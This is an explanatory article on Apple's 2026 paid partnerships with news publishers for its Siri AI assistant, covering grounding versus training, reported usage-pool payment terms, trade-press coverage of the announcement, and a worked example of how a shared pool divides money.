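# Apple's 2026 Siri AI news deals and how AI companies pay publishers

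## What did Apple announce, and what does it buy from publishers?

On 30 November 2026 Apple announced commercial partnerships that let Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, draw on the work of news publishers when it answers questions. The older Siri mostly set timers, placed calls and read out the weather. Siri AI holds conversations and uses the web to answer questions on almost any subject, including the day's news, much as ChatGPT does. Apple named 21 companies as its first partners, added "many more" without naming them, and said others would join, but it did not publish a price.

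Twelve of the 21 are American. The rest come from Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea.

| Country | Kind of publisher | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wire service (sells its reports to other outlets) | Associated Press |
| United States | Newspapers | The Washington Post, Los Angeles Times |
| United States | Newspaper chain with many local titles | USA Today Co. |
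| United States | Magazines and magazine groups | The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc., Sports Illustrated |
| United States | Television and online news | CNN, Newsmax, Axios |
| Britain | Public broadcaster | BBC |
| Britain | Newspapers | The Guardian, The Telegraph |
| Canada | Newspapers | The Globe and Mail, Toronto Star |
| Canada | Newspaper chain | Postmedia |
| Australia | Public broadcaster | Australian Broadcasting Corporation |
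| New Zealand | Public broadcaster | RNZ (Radio New Zealand) |
| South Korea | Newspaper | The Chosun Daily |

The figure of 21 is a poor guide to how many publications take part. USA Today Co. owns many local papers, and Apple mentioned four: The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean. Condé Nast publishes Vogue, Wired and The New Yorker. Hearst owns newspapers, magazines and television stations, and Apple did not specify which of them it had signed. Apple also has an unknown number of unnamed partners, so nobody outside the company can work out the total.

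The publishers on the list are also mostly English-language. None of the named companies is based in Japan, Latin America or continental Europe, although Siri AI already works in Japanese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Apple plans to add "global and regional publishers" for local news as the assistant becomes more widely available. So far, the list includes neither The New York Times nor any News Corp title.

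### From a question to an answer

A language model, the program that writes the assistant's replies, gets its general knowledge from a huge body of text collected up to a certain date, so it contains nothing about later events. To answer questions about today's news, the assistant has to fetch current documents when the question comes in and base its answer on them, which is usually called grounding.

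Much of the work happens beforehand. Apple runs a crawler, a program that automatically collects web pages, under the name Applebot, and the pages it brings back go into a searchable index. Suppose that somebody then asks what the Bank of England did with interest rates today. In outline, a grounded assistant goes through these steps:

1. The question arrives, and the software works out what sort of question it is and whether it needs the web at all.
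2. The system runs a search for current pages that match the question.
3. It picks out the relevant passages from the best matches and puts them, together with the question, into the model's input.
4. The model writes an answer from those passages.
5. The system attaches source links, which lead to pages that the answer drew on.

Apple has not fully explained how Siri AI carries out each step, but its documentation for website owners confirms the main ones. Apple states that pages collected by Applebot may supply "additional context and up-to-date content" when its models generate answers, and that those answers may include links. PPC Land's *Apple rewrites Applebot rules to feed Siri AI* (2026), a trade-press guide to the documentation, identifies this as retrieval-augmented generation, the engineers' term for the sequence above.

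Christopher Lara, who manages search for the office-supply retailer Staples, ran eight shopping queries on the test version in June and reported the results in *How Siri AI Could Change Search* (2026). A query for the best office chair for tall people produced a written answer with a panel of about a dozen sources, while "Staples office chairs" produced only a map card for the nearest shop. When Lara followed up the first query with a height and a budget, both the recommended chairs and the cited websites changed. Eight queries by one person in Massachusetts cannot establish how often any of this happens, and none of them concerned news. But they do show that one answer can rest on many publishers and that a single follow-up question can replace them all, so anyone who wants to pay publishers by use has to decide how to count use in such cases.

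The model in the fourth step is partly Google's work. In a joint statement with Apple on 12 January, Google (2026) announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June Apple described the result as five models custom-built with Google, the most capable of which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

Whether the models contain Gemini depends on whether training on its outputs counts. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Apple executive Amar Subramanya as saying that Apple trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Gemini. On that account, the four models learned to match Gemini's answers. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was preparing to pay Google about $1 billion a year for the technology,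 but the joint statement contained no figure.

### Grounding and training are separate purchases

Training rights let an AI company use a publisher's text to build or adjust a model. Training takes place before anyone asks a question. It changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and afterwards there is no good way to tell which article contributed what to a given sentence. The publisher also can't easily get its text removed from the model. In grounding, by contrast, the system reads a particular page at a particular moment, can log that it did so, and can stop when the publisher withdraws permission.

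Apple gives website owners separate controls for AI training and for appearing in Siri's answers. An owner who objects to training can exclude the label Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers, and one who objects to appearing in Siri's answers can add a "nosnippet" tag to a page.

The distinction bears on the form of payment too. AI companies pay publishers in roughly three ways:

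- A flat fee is a fixed sum for access to a publisher's content, however much of it the AI company uses.
- A per-use rate is a set price for each use, so the total bill grows as use grows.
- A usage pool is a fixed sum that the AI company divides among publishers according to how much of each one's content it uses.

A flat fee suits training best because there is little to count afterwards. Grounding leaves a record of use, which makes the other two kinds of payment possible. Press reports describe Apple's payments as tied to use.

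Apple has publicly said only that it is buying material for grounding live answers. Its announcement doesn't mention training, but that doesn't rule it out, and whether the new agreements include training rights is unknown. Apple has bought such rights before. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, mentions earlier Apple deals that covered AI training. Apple also lists data "licensed or purchased from third parties" among the material on which it trained its current models.

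### What Apple promised and what it left out

Apple made three promises on 30 November. Siri AI's answers will incorporate past and real-time reporting from the partners, so the deals cover archives as well as new stories. Answers will include links to the publisher's site or app. Apple will also sign more publishers, including regional ones.

Apple's announcement left out nearly everything a rival publisher would want to know before negotiating, including the price, how Apple would calculate payments, how long the contracts last, whether they cover AI training, and when each publisher's work would start to appear. Apple did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026), an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab.

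The Associated Press issued its own statement the same day, *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, which confirms the starting date for one partner. AP's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, called for commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation", but the statement didn't include the deal's terms either.

The source links are older than the deals. Lara saw a sources panel in June, months before Apple announced any partners. Search Engine Journal found that Apple's June launch material mentioned links only on the crawler support page, where Apple wrote that answers "may include" them. In November Apple said that answers do include links, though Scire's trial that day turned up top stories without any. Publishers did not need a contract to get a link, so links are hard to count as part of what Apple gives them in exchange under the deals.

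If Applebot was already collecting news pages and Siri AI was already using them to answer questions, what is Apple paying for?

Apple is probably paying in part for text that its crawler could not reach. Apple says that Applebot does not crawl sites that require a login or sit behind a paywall. If a publisher lets the crawler in but marks a page as subscriber-only, the page can still appear in Apple's search results, but Apple will not use its content in AI answers. The Washington Post, The Atlantic, The Telegraph and The Globe and Mail all depend on subscriptions, so much of their best reporting would have been unavailable for those answers. A licence can allow Apple to use it, but Apple has not confirmed that these licences do. It also has not said whether it will use subscriber-only articles in answers to people who do not subscribe.

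That explanation does not work for The Guardian or for the public broadcasters of Australia and New Zealand, which put their journalism online for free. Apple seems to be buying their permission and some assurance that it will last. The ordinary crawler rules include publishers by default, without payment, but a publisher can opt out at any time by adding the "nosnippet" tag. The same tag removes the description of the page from Apple's search results, leaving only the title. Some publishers will accept that, and a few may also go to court. An assistant that answers questions about the news is less valuable if the better newsrooms can drop out overnight, so a multi-year contract has value to Apple even where its crawler could already reach every word.

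### The false headlines of 2024

Apple has a particular reason to be careful with news, because its AI has misreported it before. In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that used AI to summarize notifications on a phone's lock screen, including news alerts, and some of the news summaries were false. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple after a summary of its alerts falsely stated that the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The summary appeared as if the BBC had reported it. Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025 and later brought it back in a revised form. The BBC is now one of the 21 named partners.

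MacRumors connects the episode with the new deals and argues that it gave Apple an incentive to get news right. That motive is plausible, but licensing only partly addresses the problem. The BBC's original alerts were accurate, and Apple's model introduced the error when it shortened them. The deals improve what the system can find and retrieve, which should make Siri AI less likely to repeat something from an unreliable website. They do nothing directly to improve how the model writes, so it could still garble an accurate Associated Press report while linking to it.

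### Who can use Siri AI

Only some owners of Apple devices can use Siri AI. It is still officially a beta, a version released to the public before the company considers it finished. Apple released it in English with its new operating systems on 14 September 2026 and added more languages on 26 October. It now works in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. On iPhones, it requires a 15 Pro or any model from the 16 onwards, and Apple does not offer it to children under 13.

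Regional restrictions reduce the audience further. People in the European Union can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, where most of them would use it. Apple (2026) attributed the delay on iPhones and iPads to the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets special rules for the largest technology platforms. Apple (2026) also said in its June launch release that Siri AI would not be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements there. An EU publisher that signed up today would therefore supply an assistant that most of its readers could not use on their phones.

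Apple sets daily limits on features that run on its servers, including Siri AI. The limits vary with the complexity of the request and how busy the system is. On a support page from September, Apple still said it would introduce the limits in the future, but its November announcement treats them as already in force. Apple has not published the number of questions a user gets. If it pays publishers by use, that number matters to them, because a user who reaches the limit generates no more uses that day.

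Apple intends to charge for access beyond the limits. In June it said that most plans of iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, would include increased access, according to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026). In November it referred only to expanded access "for a fee in the future". Apple named no price for that either, and did not say whether publishers would receive a share of the fee.

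## What is known about how Apple pays?

Almost everything known about the payments comes from two news reports that relied on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal published the first on 12 August 2026, while Apple was still negotiating. The Information, a subscription technology news site, published the second on 30 November, the day Apple announced the deals. Both reported that payment depends on how Apple uses a publisher's work. Apple has not confirmed either report.

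Apple did not say in its announcement that it pays anyone. It used the phrase "commercial partnerships", and the Associated Press described its own deal as a "commercial agreement". Both phrases suggest that money is involved, but either could describe a flat fee or payment by use.

### What Apple proposed in August

According to the Journal, Apple had spent several months approaching publishers about multiyear deals that would give Siri AI access to current news. Some of the Journal's sources said that Apple had proposed "a variable compensation plan", under which it would pay publishers when it used their content. They also said that it had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget" for the payments (both quoted in Mendes, *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*). Apple declined to comment.

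Apple's offer was unusual. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI* and Katz's (2026) *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content* both contrast it with the guaranteed fees that OpenAI and other large AI companies have typically paid for broad access. A publisher with a guaranteed fee knows its income when it signs, whereas its income under Apple's proposal would depend on how often people asked Siri AI about things the publisher had covered.

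Many other outlets covered the story within days, but they were retelling the Journal's article, so their coverage adds no independent evidence. The article is fairly good evidence of what Apple was offering at the time, since the Journal had several sources and The Information later reported something similar. It is much weaker evidence of what publishers signed, because they had another three and a half months to ask for changes, and some had lawyers who had already negotiated with OpenAI.

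The Journal's owner, News Corp, has a commercial agreement to supply news through Apple's services, as The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year* points out. The Next Web does not think the agreement made the Journal's reporting wrong, and there is no sign that it did.

### How much is "nine figures"?

A nine-figure sum can be anything from $100 million to just under $1 billion. Some of the coverage made it sound more exact, or more certain, than that:

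- PhoneArena described a "$100+ million deal" that Apple had proposed to publishers. The Journal's sources had spoken only of a possible budget. PhoneArena also explained nine figures as "hundreds of millions of dollars", which would rule out $100 million or $150 million. The same article has The Wall Street Journal suing OpenAI and Microsoft, when the newspaper doing so is The New York Times.
- ASCII.jp's *アップル、Siriのニュース対応で報道各社に150億円超支払いか* asks in its title whether Apple will pay news companies more than 15 billion yen. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is simply the bottom of the nine-figure range converted into yen.
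- Katz's headline refers to "9-Figure Deals", which a reader could take to mean at least $100 million for each publisher. The article itself describes a single budget for all the payments.

It is unclear from the available accounts whether the budget covers one year or the whole length of the contracts. Apple could have set aside $100 million for five years or $900 million for each year, and either would be consistent with what the Journal's sources said. In the first case, all the publishers together would receive $20 million a year, roughly what Amazon reportedly agreed to pay The New York Times alone. In the second, they would receive 45 times as much.

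The figure of $100 million came up again after Apple announced the deals. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) reports that Macworld, citing The Information, described a fixed pool of $100 million, while India Today credited the Journal with a figure of at least $100 million and possibly far more. India Today's version looks like a rewording of "nine figures". Macworld's could be a real number from people who have seen the contracts, but it reached Thesis9 through two other outlets, and Thesis9 could not confirm it with Apple or the publishers. Even if it is correct, it does not show how many years the money has to cover.

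### What The Information reported in November

The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* cites two people familiar with the deals, who said that Apple pays publishers according to how much of their content it uses and that the money comes from a pool it has set aside. This is the best available evidence about the signed agreements. Scire also wrote that payment would "reportedly" depend on use, but linked to The Information for this claim, so Scire's article is not a separate source.

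The report relies on two people, who may have known the terms of only one or two contracts, while Apple has at least 21 partners. Apple's terms with the BBC, for example, could differ from those with a regional newspaper chain. Based on the report, Apple probably pays by use in general, but there may be exceptions.

The pool was the new detail. In August, it was possible to read Apple's proposal as a per-use rate, with the nine-figure budget as a limit on the total bill. The Information's account sounds more like a usage pool. Still, "out of a pool" could describe either of two arrangements:

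1. Apple pays out the whole pool in each period and uses the counts only to decide who gets what.
2. Apple pays a set price for each use and draws on the pool until the money runs out.

If few people asked Siri AI about the news, the publishers would still share all the money in the first case, but Apple would keep most of it in the second.

The Information's headline calls this a "revenue pool", which normally means a share of what a service earns. That would be a strange basis for payment, because Apple does not yet charge for Siri AI. Money that Apple has "set aside" sounds like an ordinary budget. If so, Apple decides its size, and publishers would not automatically get more if the assistant became popular.

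### Which terms are public?

The table lists the terms that would matter most to a publisher deciding whether to sign. "Disclosed" means Apple has stated the term publicly, and "reported" means a news outlet has described it without Apple's confirmation.

| Term | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Disclosed in outline | Past and real-time reporting; Apple has not specified which archives or sections |
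| Source links | Disclosed | Apple says that answers link to the sources they used |
| Basis of payment | Reported | How much of a publisher's content Apple uses |
| Pool size | Reported, weakly | A "possible" nine-figure budget in August; $100 million according to Thesis9's third-hand account |
| Period the pool covers | Unknown | It could be one year or the whole contract |
| What counts as a use | Unknown | Press descriptions differ |
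| Guaranteed minimum | Unknown | The August proposal reportedly had no guaranteed fee |
| Duration | Reported for the proposal only | Multiyear |
| Right to leave early | Reported, weakly | Thesis9 relays a report that publishers can leave if the deal does not pay |
| Exclusivity | Unknown | Several partners also license their work to other AI companies |
| Training rights | Unknown | Thesis9 relays a report that publishers can refuse training |
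| Usage data for publishers | Unknown | Apple has announced nothing |
| Audit rights (permission to inspect Apple's records) | Unknown | Apple has announced nothing |
| Syndicated copy (articles that one outlet supplies to another) | Unknown | Apple has announced nothing |

After the size of the pool, the most important missing detail is probably the definition of a use. In the earlier example, a person asks what the Bank of England did with interest rates. Suppose Siri AI finds ten relevant pages and puts passages from five of them into the model's input. The answer draws on three of those and links to two, and the user taps one link. Depending on the contract, that question could count as ten uses, or five, three, two or one. A newspaper that supplied a key fact but did not get a link would earn money under only some of those definitions.

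The Next Web noted in August that Apple had not explained how it would count uses. Other outlets gave their own descriptions. Cult of Mac wrote that Apple would pay every time it "used or displayed" a publisher's content in Siri AI. ICTbusiness wrote in *Apple Seeking to Pay for Long-Term Siri AI News Access* that publishers could earn money based on how often Siri "relies on or cites" their reporting. Apple could owe quite different amounts under these descriptions, because an assistant can rely on an article without displaying it. The Journal's quoted sentence has only one of these terms, "used".

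The choice would have mattered on the first day, when Scire got top stories without links. If Apple counts only links, publishers earned nothing from those stories, even if the stories were based on their reporting.

Syndication makes the counting harder. One of the two links Scire got for the day's top news led to a USA Today Co. article on Yahoo News. USA Today Co. is one of Apple's partners, but Yahoo is not among the companies Apple named. Apple could credit the company that produced the article, the site where its software found it, or neither. The problem is much larger for the Associated Press, whose main business is supplying reports for other outlets to publish. If Siri AI reads an AP story on the Los Angeles Times website, two of Apple's partners have a reasonable claim to the same use.

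A guaranteed minimum would reduce the risk for publishers. The Next Web wrote that payment by use "has no floor", but that appears to be its own conclusion from the August proposal. A contract can combine payment by use with a minimum. For example, Apple could promise a publisher a certain amount each year and pay more only if the publisher's usage earned more. The large publishers had good reason to ask for a minimum, and Apple might have agreed to have them on the list at launch, but nobody has reported whether the deals include one.

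Thesis9 attributes two further claims to India Today. One is that a publisher can leave if the arrangement doesn't work financially. That would be valuable to a publisher with no guaranteed minimum, since it could stop supplying Apple if the payments turned out to be small. It would also give Apple less security than a multiyear contract normally provides.

The other claim is that publishers can refuse to let Apple train models on their stories and still appear in Siri's answers. This could be true without being something the partners negotiated, since the Applebot-Extended label already gives every website owner that choice.

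Apple can't have bought the sole right to use the Associated Press's journalism in AI products, because AP also has agreements with other AI companies. Thesis9 lists OpenAI's existing agreements with AP, The Atlantic and Axios, and reports that AP signed with Anthropic in November, the same month as Apple's announcement. Apple could have bought something narrower, such as a few minutes' head start on breaking stories, but there is no evidence that it did.

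The Next Web argues that publishers can audit usage-based payments only if they can see the usage count. Under a usage pool, a publisher would need to know the total for all publishers as well as its own, because its share depends on both. Apple might be reluctant to provide much detail because it promotes Siri AI partly on privacy, and a log that let an auditor check individual answers would also show what people had asked. Apple could give publishers monthly totals without revealing any questions, but they would have to trust that it had counted correctly.

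Some details of Apple's payments may come out in publishers' company accounts. USA Today Co. and People Inc. are publicly traded and report their revenue every quarter. But either company could combine Apple's payments with its other licensing income, and outsiders would then see only the total.

### Apple has run a usage pool before

Apple News+, launched in 2019, is a monthly subscription to a large collection of magazines and newspapers. Shortly before the launch, The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple wanted to keep about half of the subscription revenue and divide the rest among publishers according to how much time subscribers spent with their articles.

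That is close to the arrangement that The Information describes for Siri AI, so the idea will have been familiar to many of the publishers on Apple's list. But the News+ pool comes from subscriptions and grows when more people sign up, whereas Apple seems to have chosen the Siri AI sum itself. Reading time is also fairly easy to measure in News+, because the app can record how long an article stays open. Siri AI may write two sentences from four articles that the user never opens, which leaves no reading time to measure.

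The Next Web writes that News+ has provided meaningful revenue for a handful of titles. But some publishers were unhappy with their content deals and ended the partnerships, according to MacRumors's summary of the Journal's August report. Neither gives figures, so it is hard to know how typical the successes were.

The New York Times was the best-known publisher to leave Apple's news services. It had never joined News+, but in June 2020 it withdrew from the free Apple News app, complaining that Apple gave it little direct relationship with readers and little control over the business. The same objection applies more strongly to an assistant that answers questions directly, since the reader may never see the publisher's page.

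### The 2023 offer for archives

Apple's first known attempt to buy news for AI had a different purpose, which was to train its models. In December 2023 The New York Times reported that Apple had approached Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, which owned People and many other magazines, about using their archives. Apple had proposed multiyear deals worth at least $50 million, according to *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI*, MacRumors' summary of the report. As with the nine-figure budget, it is unclear from the summary whether that sum was for each publisher or for all of them together.

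Apple's executives had reportedly been debating how to get enough data. They were reluctant to take it from the open web because of the company's emphasis on privacy, and licensed archives offered an alternative. Some publishers were pleased that Apple had asked, since other AI companies had trained on published news without permission. Others were lukewarm because they thought the terms were too broad and Apple was vague about how it would apply generative AI to news.

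The vagueness was a serious problem for publishers because an archive licence with few restrictions might have helped Apple build a competing news product. Publishers would have had to set a price before knowing whether that would happen. By 2026 Apple could show them the product, but a payment that depends on use is hard to value before anybody has used the service.

Two of the three companies from 2023 are connected to the new deals. Condé Nast and People Inc., the publishing business that IAC owned, are both named partners. Apple did not name NBC News, but it could be among the unnamed partners.

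It isn't clear whether the earlier agreements that gave Apple training rights grew out of the 2023 talks, because Engadget and MacRumors do not name the publishers or give the prices in their summaries. If any of those publishers now supply Siri AI, Apple may already have the right to train on their archives. It might then still train on their work even if a new contract covered only grounding.

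## How did the news industry's own press describe the deals?

A publisher deciding whether to sign with Apple would probably look first at the outlets that cover the news business. On 30 November those outlets had little information beyond Apple's release, which left out the price, and The Information's short report of a usage pool. They still described the deals quite differently, some as a partnership and others as a plan by Apple to pay for news.

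### Partnership, deal or payment?

The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for American news publishers, kept closest to Apple's wording. Its notice, *Apple Announces Partnership with News Organizations to Expand access to News Content* (2026), is bylined "Staff" and has nearly the same title as Apple's release. The Alliance's summary refers to "a large collection of news publishers", close to Apple's "a broad range of news publishers".

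Editor and Publisher, a trade magazine for the newspaper industry, covered the announcement as business news under the headline *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Its introduction says the financial terms "were not disclosed" and raises questions about the value of original journalism, "publishers' negotiating power" and whether AI licensing could bring in meaningful referrals and revenue. The magazine added those questions itself, since Apple wrote nothing about bargaining.

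The same introduction describes the deals as "extending the reach" of the publishers' journalism to Apple users. That is true if reach includes people who get an answer based on a Detroit News article, but they may never notice which newspaper the facts came from.

Nieman Lab, part of the Nieman Foundation for Journalism at Harvard, was the bluntest of the three. Its headline was "Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers". In August, Scire had written there only that Apple "may start paying". The new headline links directly to Apple's release, in which Apple does not mention payment.

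Outlets with a wider readership mostly chose wording in between. Reuters' *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026) describes Apple as "partnering" with publishers. Welch's *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push* (2026), published by the entertainment trade site TheWrap, follows Apple's wording and repeats the company's claim of "long-standing support of the journalism industry". TechCrunch, a technology news site, wrote that Apple "strikes deals". Telecompaper, a telecoms trade publication, used "signs up" in *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses*.

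| Outlet | Headline wording | Wording on money |
|---|---|---|
| News/Media Alliance | "Announces partnership" | Calls the partnerships "commercial" |
| Editor and Publisher | "Strikes AI deals" | Terms not disclosed |
| Nieman Lab (Scire) | "Will pay publishers" | Apple will pay, reportedly by use |
| Reuters | "Taps news publishers" | None in the opening paragraphs |
| TheWrap (Welch) | "Partners with" | Calls the partnerships "commercial" |
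| TechCrunch | "Strikes deals" | Terms not disclosed; cites The Information on the pool |
| Telecompaper | "Signs up" | Apple compensates publishers; no details disclosed |

Some of the difference is probably due to time. CNA's *Apple taps news publishers to power responses from Siri AI* (2026), a Singapore broadcaster's copy of the Reuters story, went online at 10:38 a.m. New York time. TheWrap published at 11:11 a.m. Scire's post appeared at 2:36 p.m., and by then Scire had asked Apple for comment, found The Information's report and asked Siri AI for the news to see whether it linked to its sources. Scire did not quote any publishers, but Deadline, another entertainment trade site, got a statement from CNN.

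### How the reports handled the money

Scire wrote that Apple had announced it would "begin paying publishers for news content", but Apple had announced "commercial partnerships", which is vaguer. Telecompaper made a similar change when summarizing Apple's release. Apple wrote that the collaboration improves the information Siri AI can provide "while continuing Apple's long-standing support of the journalism industry". Telecompaper followed the first half of that sentence but changed the second half to "while compensating the news sources for their journalism".

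Both outlets are very likely right that Apple pays, but either article could lead a reader to think that Apple had publicly committed to paying. Apple has made no such public commitment and has left itself free to describe the arrangement later in almost any way.

Scire also reported that pay would depend on use but did not mention the pool. A publisher who read only that post might assume a set price for each use, and so have no reason to worry about how much Siri AI used other publishers' work.

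An error from August also resurfaced. Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026) cites TheWrap for the claim that Apple had been preparing to offer some publishers "nine-figure deals", but the Journal's sources had described a single budget for all publishers. Deals of $100 million with each of the 21 named partners would cost Apple $2.1 billion.

Inquisitr added that it was not immediately known whether "either payment arrangement" applied to the final deals. That warning was sensible for the August figure but too cautious for the pool, because The Information's sources were describing agreements Apple had already struck.

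The volume of coverage makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some articles repeat the same reporting. The Reuters story ran both in India's Deccan Chronicle and on CNA's site. Inquisitr, which discloses that its newsroom uses AI tools to produce stories, drew its article from TechCrunch, Deadline, TheWrap, Variety and company announcements. These accounts trace back to The Information on the central question of how Apple divides the money.

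### What background did readers get?

Reuters described the deals in the context of two problems for publishers. Search engines are sending them fewer readers now that AI-generated answers appear in search results, and publishers are suing to stop AI companies from training models on their work without permission.

Both are real, but neither fits the Apple deals very well. The lawsuits that Reuters mentions concern training, whereas Apple has said only that it is buying material for grounding. Siri AI also answers questions without a visit to a website, so Apple may be paying publishers partly for a loss of readers that its own product will add to.

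According to Inquisitr, TechCrunch presented Apple as more willing to work with news organisations than the AI companies that publishers are suing. But OpenAI, which The New York Times is suing, already has agreements with several of Apple's partners, and TechCrunch itself listed them, Thesis9 reports. Signing contracts with publishers therefore doesn't set Apple apart, though it could still be easier to deal with than OpenAI.

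Variety, which covers the entertainment business, noted that Apple agreed in May to pay $250 million to settle a class action over the delayed release of its improved Siri. The company had already disappointed customers once, so it had good reason to want an assistant that could handle the news.

### Partners reporting on their own deals

The Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, The Guardian and Axios all report on Apple, and all five are on its list of partners. Their reporters may know nothing about the contracts, but they work for organisations that stand to receive money from the company they cover. The usual remedy is a sentence in the article telling readers so.

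The form of payment affects how serious the conflict of interest is. A flat fee stays the same whether or not a newsroom's readers use Siri AI. If Apple pays a set price for each use, a favourable review that persuaded more people to try the assistant could earn the publisher a little more. If Apple pays out a fixed pool in full, that incentive disappears because more questions would not make the pool bigger, though each publisher would still want Apple to renew the programme.

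The Associated Press and the BBC both announced their deals in corporate statements, where their interest in the deals is obvious. Readers can more easily miss that interest in news coverage, especially AP's. Other outlets republish AP's articles and can edit them, so a local newspaper might cut a disclosure at the bottom of an AP story about Apple.

A reader who finds no disclosure in an article about Siri AI can check whether the publication is among the 21 named partners, but a publication missing from that list could still be one of Apple's unnamed partners.

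The News/Media Alliance has a different kind of conflict. It represents publishers as a group, and Apple may be paying some of its members but not others. It also runs its own AI licensing programme. Praising Apple could annoy members without a deal, and criticising it could embarrass members with one. The Alliance's notice mostly repeated Apple's wording, which was a safe way to report the news to both groups.

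### What the participating publishers said

None of the partners' statements quoted in this coverage mentions a price. They dwell on accuracy, trust and intellectual property.

USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, said its deal covers local journalism from more than 200 newsrooms as well as USA Today's national reporting. "Apple values intellectual property and understands that accurate answers start with trusted journalism," its chief executive, Michael Reed, said in a statement quoted by Inquisitr. Reed also said the deal extends a long relationship that already includes Apple News, Apple News+, Apple Podcasts and the App Store. That relationship makes his praise less surprising, because a company that relies on Apple to distribute so much of its work has little to gain from publicly criticizing the deal's terms.

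The Associated Press used very similar language. Its chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, said that "accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting". Two companies could easily choose the same four opening words by chance. Apple might instead have suggested themes to its partners before the launch, as companies often do for joint announcements, but there is no direct evidence of that.

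Heitmann's statement also reads like a pitch to other customers. It opens by claiming that the world's leading technology companies rely on AP, and it describes technology companies as a growing part of AP's business. Heitmann called on technology companies in general to provide fair compensation, but did not say that Apple's terms were fair.

CNN said the agreement fits an AI strategy that "ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property". A spokesperson added that the network has several commercial AI partnerships and is talking to other companies. CNN evidently wants other buyers to know it is open to offers.

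Publishers have a legal reason to keep mentioning intellectual property. When American courts decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use, they consider, among other things, its effect on the market for the original work. A publisher that already sells licences to AI companies can point to a market that the copying harms. Each new deal may therefore help publishers a little in court, even if it brings in less money than they had hoped.

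The BBC put more weight on its public role. Peter Archer wrote for the broadcaster that "trusted, impartial journalism has never been more important" as people increasingly use AI services to follow the news. Two years earlier, the BBC had complained when Apple's software attached a false headline to its name. The BBC said its real-time coverage would help inform Siri AI's answers, but supplying it gives the broadcaster no control over how the model words them.

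All these statements come from publishers that signed. A publisher that turned down the Siri AI offer would have had no launch-day press release to explain why.

### Criticism of the approach

In August, before Apple had announced any partners, Caswell criticized its approach in *Apple's Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem*, a column for the consumer technology site Tom's Guide. Caswell called paying publishers "a strong start" but argued that it could not be Apple's whole answer to how news works now. Caswell wanted an assistant that would not force a choice between established journalism and "the people documenting events in real time". It would separate confirmed claims from unconfirmed ones, show where they came from and explain why they were attracting attention.

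The November list does little to address this objection. Every company Apple named is an established media business, and Apple says it plans to add more publishers. Source links, when they appear, could help with Caswell's second request. To meet the other two, Siri AI would have to compare accounts and show where they disagree, and buying more articles does not by itself make it do that.

The partners would presumably reply that their job is to check claims. When a video of an explosion spreads online, somebody has to find out where and when it was filmed, and an assistant that can draw on AP or the BBC is more likely to have that information. But Caswell had already accepted this argument for including professional newsrooms, and was asking what Apple would do about everyone else.

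Thesis9 warned that the arrangement could favour large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles in the programme, because income would depend on how often Siri AI uses each outlet. USA Today Co.'s statement is more hopeful and describes the assistant using local reporting whenever somebody asks about their hometown. Both could be right, since a newspaper in Indianapolis might be the best source for every question about Indianapolis and still earn very little if most people ask Siri AI about national politics.

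## How does a shared pool divide the money?

Under a usage pool, a publisher's income depends on how often other publishers' work is used, as well as its own. The formulas for the three kinds of payment show this. Let uᵢ be the number of times Apple uses one publisher's work in a year, and U the total for all publishers.

- A flat fee pays F, whatever uᵢ turns out to be.
- A per-use rate pays r × uᵢ, where r is the price of one use.
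- A usage pool pays P × uᵢ / U, where P is the size of the pool.

Apple has published none of these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the pool is $100 million a year, and Siri AI uses publishers' work 100 million times in that year, including 8 million uses of one newspaper chain's work. The chain accounts for 8% of the uses, so it gets 8% of the pool, or $8 million. A fixed rate of $1 per use would pay it the same amount.

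| What happens | Chain's uses | All uses | Chain's income from the pool | Chain's income at $1 per use | Apple's bill at $1 per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 million | 100 million | $8 million | $8 million | $100 million |
| Total use doubles, the chain's stays level | 8 million | 200 million | $4 million | $8 million | $200 million |
| Newcomers add 25 million uses | 8 million | 125 million | $6.4 million | $8 million | $125 million |
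| Everybody's use doubles | 16 million | 200 million | $8 million | $16 million | $200 million |
| Everybody's use falls by 90% | 0.8 million | 10 million | $8 million | $0.8 million | $10 million |

With the pool, Apple pays $100 million in every case. Because publishers share that fixed amount, the chain's income can fall by half even if its usage stays the same, or stay flat even if its usage doubles. If the chain alone gained another million uses, it would earn about $911,000 more, and other publishers would together earn that much less.

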